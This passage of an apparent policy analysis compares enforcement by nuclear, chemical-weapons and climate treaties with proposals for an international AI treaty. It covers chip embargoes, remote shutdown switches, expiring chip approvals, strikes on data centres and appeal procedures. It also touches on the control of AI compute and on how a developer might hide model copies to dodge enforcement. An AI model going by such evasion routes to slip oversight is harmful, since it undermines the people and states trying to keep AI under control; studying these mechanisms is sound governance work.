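| Role of courts | Arbitration of some disputes | International Court of Justice, if both states agree | International Court of Justice, if both states agree | International Court of Justice, if both states agree |

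### North Korea leaves the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Within months, IAEA laboratories found evidence of several batches from different years in samples from the plant, which contradicted the declaration. Plutonium turns into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated.

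American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the notice left.

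In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, arguing that only one day remained on its earlier withdrawal notice. In February, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council again, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

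The IAEA exposed North Korea's false declaration within a year of gaining access, but it could not force the country to open its waste sites, stay in the treaty or give up its plutonium. Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions as a precedent for penalising a state that has already left a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop the nuclear programme. Monitoring of the sanctions weakened in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations.

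### Iran from 2002 to the war of 2026

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then documented 18 years of undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA's board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It declared non-compliance in September 2005 and sent the case to the Security Council in a second resolution the following February, according to MyJoyOnline's report on the 2025 vote.

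This time the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, with Russian and Chinese support. Together with American and European measures against Iranian oil, they helped produce the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection, and the Council suspended its sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the next year.

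The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure called snapback. A participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto would help the accusers restore sanctions, whereas it normally lets an accused state's allies block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. Russia and China did not have enough votes to stop it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, though both countries reject them as legally void.

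By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran. On 12 June 2025 the board had again found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain evidence of undeclared nuclear material after more than six years of questions. Israel attacked the next day. The finding did not authorize force, and Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote. Still, the timing made it easier for Iran to portray the inspectors as part of the campaign against it.

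| Date | What the board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for information on uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
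| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the opponents in the June 2025 vote. Niger replaced Burkina Faso in the later votes. The IAEA Statute obliges the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board put this off after June 2025 to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). The report that followed 15 months later was the first on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, 2026).

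Pressure also reduced Iran's cooperation. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after the vote of November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement with the IAEA on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. In June 2026 the board called access and information "essential and urgent", according to the journalist Liechtenstein (2026) in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. Under the standard safeguards agreement, those words oblige a state to act without delay, even if it disputes the demand, but Iran still refused.

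A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026 and was still going on in September, according to the Associated Press (2026). Iran's ambassador told the board that the attacks made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The United States and its European allies replied, in a statement published by the UK government (2026), that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to stay away and that no state may suspend safeguards.

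Iran has the weaker legal argument, since its safeguards agreement has no exception for war. But the United States sponsored the resolutions while it was bombing Iran, which makes the board look less like a neutral judge. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure. The IAEA's director told an interviewer that the uranium inspectors can no longer locate could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

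### Naming the culprit in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn. The Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons and warned of measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force.

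Chlorine attacks in Syria began within months. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which started work in 2014, could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. In August 2015 the UN Security Council therefore created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

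The OPCW's council adopted a decision on the investigators' reports in November 2016 and told the Director-General to keep the Security Council informed. But Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, and the investigation ended in November.

Supporters of the investigation then turned to the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this gave the organisation a new power without amending the treaty. The objection had some basis, because the convention does not mention attribution. But the convention also lets the conference act to ensure compliance, which is hard to do without identifying who broke the rules.

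In April 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, with sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites linked to the attacks, but Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the council or hold any office in the organisation.

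The penalty came four years after the attacks and did not affect Syria's economy. The OPCW had few other penalties available. Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but Article VIII of the convention prohibits depriving a state of membership. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later, both times without Security Council authorization.

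The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 finally changed Syria's conduct. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to more than 11 years of obstruction before then. In May 2026 the organisation announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government never declared. The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July and approved plans to destroy some of the weapons, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus. The suspension did not end the attacks, but it meant the OPCW could offer the new government the return of Syria's rights.

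### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch was the most court-like body in the three treaty families. Its ten members served as individuals, not as government delegates. An expert review team or any state could bring a case, and the accused state could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. The branch could then declare a breach by a three-quarters majority that included most of its members from industrialised countries and most from developing countries.

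A country that exceeded its emissions limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada's limit for 2008 to 2012 was about 2.79 billion tonnes, and it emitted about 3.5 billion:

(3.5 − 2.79) × 1.3 ≈ 0.92 billion tonnes

Canada's next allowance would therefore have shrunk by more than a year's worth of its emissions. Canada would also have had to submit a plan for getting back within its limit, and would have lost the right to sell emission permits. Instead, the government gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended. The environment minister put the cost of staying and meeting the target at 14 billion Canadian dollars.

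A government that stayed in the protocol but expected to miss its limit could soften the penalty by negotiating a looser limit for the next period, or avoid it by refusing to accept one. The protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty binding, but governments adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision, so lawyers disagreed about whether a country had to obey.

The branch did better with smaller penalties. In April 2008 it found that Greece lacked a reliable system for calculating its emissions and barred it from carbon trading. Greece repaired the system, and the branch readmitted it that November. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also lost trading rights because of problems in their emissions accounts, and later regained them. These cases went well because the countries could fix the faults within months, the penalties cost them money, and complying ended the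 penalties. An AI body might handle late or careless chip registers in the same way.

Under the Paris Agreement, a committee of 12 experts deals with compliance, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a state has not submitted a target or a required report. It can then talk to the government, suggest a plan or publish a finding that the report is missing. It may not judge whether a target is adequate or declare a breach when a state misses its target.

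National courts have sometimes gone further. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that states are not entirely free to choose their targets, and that a state that breaches its climate duties may owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, but national judges can use it.

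None of this prevents a country from withdrawing. President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year after the formal notice. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention. The United States left Paris even though the agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties, while the threat of a penalty had given Canada a reason to leave the Kyoto Protocol.

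### Certificates, trade bars and chip embargoes

The AI proposals mostly penalize violations through trade restrictions. Trager and colleagues propose import bans that could cover any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. Shipping already works somewhat like this, because ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of international standards.

Each government loses business by joining a trade ban, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. If country A lost its certificate and country B kept buying from A, B could lose its own certificate. Avoiding punishing an offender would then take political effort, as punishing one normally does.

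The trade restrictions could also break up the system. If the United States lost its certificate, every other country would have to choose between the American market and the certified group. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's exit could lead others to leave, resulting in a weaker agreement or none. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce on goods made with AI, since customs officers can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model. A ban on AI models and services themselves would be much easier to enforce.

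Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, who found that treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments attach trade terms to goals they already share, but the Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that the terms themselves help. Since 2000, its members have not been allowed to trade chemicals on its second list with non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

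A chip embargo, like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would not stop a country from using the chips it already had. If a country owns 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, then in one year they can perform

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

That is enough for about 35 training runs of 3.6 × 10^25 operations each, the same size as the run in the earlier examples. The embargo also could not stop a dangerous run that had already started.

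Withdrawal raises the same problem, because a country that leaves takes its chips with it. MIRI's draft requires the country to surrender or disable them during the notice period, but its government might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention several safeguards that would depend less on its cooperation. The United States and China could build switches into their chip clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

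Expiring approvals look the most promising of these. They don't require an attack, and the members can restore service if the dispute ends. But a country would have to trust its rivals not to cut off its hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute, so it would want to keep those on separate hardware. Engineers would also have to make locks that a capable state could not remove.

### Should a treaty authorise force?

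Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation. The other member must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. This is slow, since 10,000 chips running at the usual speed could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about three days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members could attack data centres only as a last resort.

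A member may act alone, without waiting for the council, if it has credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. According to MIRI, it must also limit harm to civilians, publicly explain its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate.

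Scher and colleagues argue that states already attack programmes they fear, regardless of treaties. They cite the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Written conditions for such attacks might prevent some abuses, and an open threat might deter a government that regards superintelligence as a prize. A treaty that allows only sanctions would offer too little protection to governments that believe superintelligence could kill everyone.

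Data centres are also easier to attack than enrichment plants. They stand above ground and use a great deal of electricity. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 advanced chips cost about $3 billion, and a country under embargo could not replace them for years. Force has sometimes worked against nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

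The law is a serious obstacle to using force. Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the draft invokes, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and most governments deny that a state may strike first against a threat that is not imminent. The Charter also prevails over other treaties. Members could perhaps consent in advance to force on their own territory, but not on behalf of a country that never joined.

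Under MIRI's draft, the attacker would also judge its own evidence. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain, which claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, invaded within two weeks and found no such programme. The draft's council would review an attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

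Bombing can also leave inspectors knowing less about a country's programme. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme. The strikes on Iran in 2025 wrecked plants that inspectors had been visiting, and the IAEA then lost track of Iran's uranium. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its model elsewhere and move its work to smaller, better-hidden sites after an attack.

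Between the United States and China, the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither would calmly accept missiles on its territory because they counted as measured under a treaty. The clause would matter more to weaker countries. A great power could attack them on its own evidence, and they would have agreed beforehand not to object. If a treaty has to mention force, it should at least require that technical staff from neutral countries first find that a rule was broken. That would take days in an emergency, but the draft already lets the technical body cut off a monitored training run, and wider use of such switches would prevent many emergencies.

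### Who hears an appeal?

Suppose inspectors report that a company secretly trained a large model, and the company replies that the inspectors misread its logs. Except under Euratom, the company could not take its case to the treaty organisation, because only states have standing there. It would have to persuade its own government to take up the case, or sue its national authority at home. Euratom penalises companies directly, and the German fuel manufacturer ANF was able to challenge its penalty in the European courts.

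States do not have much more recourse. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state take part in the board's discussion of a dispute and sends many disagreements to arbitration. But it excludes from arbitration the most important one, a finding that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The IAEA's *Joint Statement by several Member States on Agenda Item 6(f)* records the objections that Iran, Russia, China and four other governments had the agency circulate before the June 2025 vote, but no judge had to rule on them.

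Kyoto's compliance procedure included a narrow right of appeal. A state that the enforcement branch had penalised for exceeding its emissions limit could appeal to the conference within 45 days, on the ground that the branch had denied it due process. The conference, which was a body of governments and not an independent court, could send the decision back by a three-quarters majority but could not reconsider the facts.

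Courts may refuse to apply an international penalty that its target cannot contest. In 2001 a UN committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure against him in 2008 because it violated his right to defend himself. The next year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. An AI body that blacklisted companies would probably meet the same resistance from courts.

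A workable appeal would need judges independent of the inspectors and the accusing government, technical experts to advise them, and a way to test secret evidence. Some British and Canadian courts use security-cleared lawyers who see the intelligence on the accused's behalf but may not discuss it with the accused. In an AI case, such a lawyer could also examine another company's code or a satellite image without passing it on.

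Speed would be harder to achieve. In June 2018 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that it could hear Qatar's complaint about neighbours that had closed their airspace to it. The neighbours appealed to the International Court of Justice, which upheld the ruling in July 2020, so it took two years to settle only whether the council could hear the case. A losing government can also avoid a ruling at the World Trade Organization by appealing, because the appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments.

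An AI treaty could deal with delay by keeping a pause in force while the judges decide, with a deadline of perhaps ten days. If 10,000 chips rent for $2.50 an hour each, the pause would cost

10,000 × 2.50 × 24 × 10 = $6 million

The international body could repay that sum if the company won. The expense would be justified, because the alternative is to let a possibly dangerous run finish during the hearing. Removing a whole country's certificate, however, would also hurt companies that had obeyed every rule. Trager and colleagues propose letting the organisation check individual companies at a government's request, and it could use those checks to keep the market open to companies that passed.

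### Did the IAEA and the OPCW fail?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" can point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons, Iran enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and Syria gassed its own citizens after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. They can argue that if the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies could not stop poor and isolated states, a similar body for AI could hardly restrain the United States or China.

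Wasil replies in part that such organisations verify compliance and states enforce it. Several cases support this. The IAEA exposed North Korea's false declaration, but the Security Council waited until after a nuclear test to act. Investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks, but Russia protected Syria from sanctions. The IAEA was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003, but the United States and Britain went to war anyway.

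But the defence doesn't cover everything. The IAEA and the OPCW have both been much better at checking sites they could enter than at discovering secret ones. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz, Israeli intelligence found the Syrian reactor, and the OPCW learned about many of Syria's hidden weapons only when a new government let it look. The board's delays over Iran were not the inspectors' fault, but they were still failures of the IAEA, because the board is part of the agency.

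Verification without enforcement still has value. The 2015 agreement with Iran depended on it, and Wasil notes that agreements can be worth having even if compliance rises and falls over the decades. He wants an AI treaty to gain time for safety research, so it need not last for ever, but decisions under it must keep up with the technology. More than four years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions on Iran, and four between the Ltamenah attacks and Syria's suspension. AI developers would train several generations of models in four years.

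An AI treaty could shorten this process by copying the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal. If technical staff reported a serious breach, new chip deliveries to the country would stop after a few days unless the council voted to let them continue. If the council deadlocked, the penalty would stay in place. Iran accepted snapback while sanctions were badly damaging its economy, but the leading AI powers are under no such pressure.

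## Which governments would consent to such a body

An international body can usually inspect only countries that have agreed to let it in. The exceptions, such as Iraq after 1991, have mostly been defeated or isolated states. Governments accepted rules on nuclear material, toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases partly because they received benefits in return. An AI treaty would need to offer comparable benefits, above all to the United States and China, which lead in AI and would give up the most.

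### What governments received in return

Most states that joined the NPT had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them. In exchange they got help with civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament talks, and inspections that made it harder for their neighbours to build a bomb. These terms explain only part of their consent, because the major powers also guaranteed the security of states that complied and threatened those that did not, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024).

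West Germany and Japan worried that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries but not the American one. In December 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too. The United States gave up little, because the offer excluded military sites, but it made the treaty easier to accept. An American offer to admit inspectors to civilian data centres might have a similar effect.

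The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and set no date for disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. India rejected the NPT as discriminatory and built a bomb. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

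The Chemical Weapons Convention removed this division by giving every member the same duties. It also promised developing countries help if anyone attacked them with chemical weapons, and freer trade in chemicals for peaceful use. But the Australia Group, a club of exporting countries, kept its own controls on chemical exports, and Iran and others have long complained that these controls break the promise. The equal duties also cover only chemical weapons, and Egypt has stayed out, citing Israel's nuclear arsenal.

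The Paris Agreement let each government set its own emissions target. In the last hours of the talks, the American delegation got "shall" changed to "should" in the clause on rich countries' emissions cuts, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. Poorer countries got a promise of money. Rich countries had pledged $100 billion a year by 2020 but did not reach that sum until 2022. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion that developing countries had sought. Many of the countries that suffer most from climate change have emitted very little, but the decision adopting the agreement rules out using the agreement's clause on climate damage to claim compensation.

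The closest equivalent for AI would be access to the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the most advanced models in a few countries and letting everyone else use them through an API, which sends requests to a model on its owner's computers. Many governments would value this. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, told UN News (2026) that some countries still struggle with basic connectivity. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, says that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules.

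Access to AI models through an API is a weaker benefit than a reactor. A country with a reactor and a store of fuel can run it for a year or more after a quarrel with its supplier, whereas an AI company can cut off an API in seconds. A treaty would therefore have to guarantee supply, perhaps by placing copies of approved models in data centres in several regions, though this would also create more places where someone could steal them.

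### Weapons that great powers gave up

Access to AI would give the United States and China nothing that they lack. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it. They consider several treaties that look like exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts at the time thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.
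- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely given up on putting them there. It restricted deployment but not development, and violations would have been easy to see.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

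The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the same pattern, even though it sent inspectors into the territory of great powers. Troops can protect themselves against gas with masks and suits, and the countries with the largest stockpiles, Russia and the United States, also had nuclear weapons.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for the argument. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the most prized weapons at sea, and scrapped many of them. But they could still build submarines and smaller warships, and battleships in a harbour were easy to count. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty suggests that great powers can agree to limit an important weapon for about a decade. A limit of that length on AI could still be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

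Emery-Xu and colleagues write that before accepting verified limits, a government would want to know how soon it would discover that a rival was cheating, how long the rival would need to gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could stop it before then. The government would also want to know whether it would be worse off than before if the agreement collapsed. Arms control normally relies partly on the threat of retaliation in kind, but with AI, a single successful violation might give the cheater such a large advantage that nobody could retaliate.

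The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their warheads in the START treaties because each could already retaliate after any attack, so one more warhead added little. It is uncertain whether progress in AI will bring similarly small gains beyond some point. Limits would be easier to accept if it did, but the incentive to race would persist if each new model brought a large military advantage.

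### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept verified limits, so they also consider an international monopoly. One international body would control something essential to building the most advanced AI, such as the supply of top chips. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American government study that became the basis of the Baruch Plan. The report's drafters unanimously concluded that inspections alone could not provide security against nuclear weapons.

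A monopoly would make violations easier to recognise. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors who find 10,000 chips in a declared data centre still have to establish what the chips are computing. If only the international body may own a cluster of that size, finding one elsewhere is enough to establish a violation. The body might also need less protection from competitors over time, because a rival might be unable to catch up if the cost of frontier AI kept rising. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and the EU together might be able to build a lead that rivals couldn't close.

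A government or the organisation's own leaders could take control of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss technical keys that would let each major power block a training run, and suggest placing the computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. They expect developing countries to hesitate before trusting richer ones with so much power. They concede that more efficient training could let others catch up with less hardware.

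The historical objection that led to this plan also applies to it. A government that won't let foreigners count its chips is unlikely to hand the chips over. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly might have to emerge through market concentration, and conclude that it is too early to say which kind of control is most feasible.

They find a stronger precedent for a non-proliferation club, in which the leading powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading. Such a club needs less consent, because exporters can restrict sales without asking the buyers. But companies that want to sell and allies that want to buy tend to weaken it. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls. A club would also leave its own members free to race each other.

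### The case for a deal between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not do what its owner wants and could destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. If so, the United States and China would not be giving up a usable weapon and would not need a substitute for one. The researchers' proposed agreement would also let both countries keep today's AI and its economic benefits.

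Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that an agreement is in every country's rational interest, as it was with nuclear risks, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026).

A simple model shows what would have to be true for a government to agree. Suppose that it values winning the race at +1, losing at −1 and a mutual halt at 0, and values a catastrophe at −K. It expects a catastrophe with probability p, and if there is none, it expects to win with probability w. It should prefer the halt when

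p × K > (1 − p) × (2w − 1)

If the two countries are evenly matched, w is 0.5 and the right side is zero, so any risk of catastrophe favours a halt. Suppose one government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. If it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing, it should agree to halt once it puts the risk above about 4%. If it considers losing to its rival just as bad as a catastrophe, the risk has to exceed 29%.

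These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the chance that the rival cheats. But it still shows why the country in the lead would be harder to persuade, and why a government's fear of its rival could matter as much as its view of AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise think limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead.

The reply from MIRI's side is strongest for systems that nobody could control, and weaker for AI that finds software flaws or plans military operations and mostly does what its owner wants. A limit on computation would also stop some of that useful military work, so a government would have to believe the danger justified the loss. Some governments might prefer smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping later. The treaty published by If Anyone Builds It advises against waiting, on the grounds that the situation is already out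 of hand and may not become clearer in time.

### American opposition and China's own organisation

The American government currently opposes any new international AI body. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later the government prepared to press the other G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI, as Stan reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

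That meeting, in North Carolina, ended on 2 September 2026 with a consensus statement. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" (G20, 2026), while allowing for international discussions. They also favoured applying existing rules for each sector over writing new ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result a historic moment of unity (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). The statement is not binding and does not forbid a treaty, but American diplomats can now cite it to oppose one.

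Wilkinson and colleagues explain the American position by self-interest. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to let other countries constrain them. This explanation overlooks that American law can't control what Chinese developers do. A future administration that feared Chinese AI more than foreign inspectors might consent to such a body. Even then, a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

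China has created an international body of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as beneficial, safe and equitable AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, reports that eight more countries soon joined. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

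WAICO has a council that makes decisions and can set up further bodies, and a secretariat that carries those decisions out. Its priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. SESEC's account of the agreement stresses respect for national sovereignty and mentions no power to inspect members, demand reports or impose penalties. WAICO therefore looks much more like a development agency than like the OPCW. It offers poorer countries the kind of benefit that helped to win support for the NPT, without asking them to accept inspections, so a Western proposal that offered only rules would be less attractive to them.

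China supports global governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues write that it can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An agreement that only counted chips would avoid that objection. Persuading China to accept a halt would be harder. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that China remembers missing the industrial revolution and the humiliation that followed, and has no intention of missing this one. Garekar also mentions early efforts by the two powers to set up a dialogue on AI safety.

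### The September call, Singapore and Britain

The governments most openly in favour of a compliance body mostly do not have companies that it would check. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for control of frontier AI, led by Norway and Finland. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission supported it at that point, fewer than the 30 or more countries reported in some accounts. Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. They asked UN members to consider a new body that could set standards and "verify compliance". The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

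Germany, Canada and Australia also belong to the G20, whose ministers had endorsed national sovereignty over technology three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a sovereign state can choose to join a treaty. But these governments evidently want more than the United States would let the G20 endorse.

Singapore went further four days later. At the UN General Assembly, Balakrishnan proposed exploring a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and suggested that AI may need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Garekar reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common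 legal framework.

Britain wants to help the two camps reach a deal. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented it as an honest broker, as Stanciuc writes in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact". He also quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned him that companies now use AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

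The compact would have four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

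The third guardrail comes closest to verification, but the announcement doesn't name a body to carry it out or a penalty for refusing. The G20 can't compel anyone, so a compact agreed there would depend on national laws. Britain doesn't yet have a frontier AI law and intends to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments may wonder why they should bind their companies before Britain binds its own.

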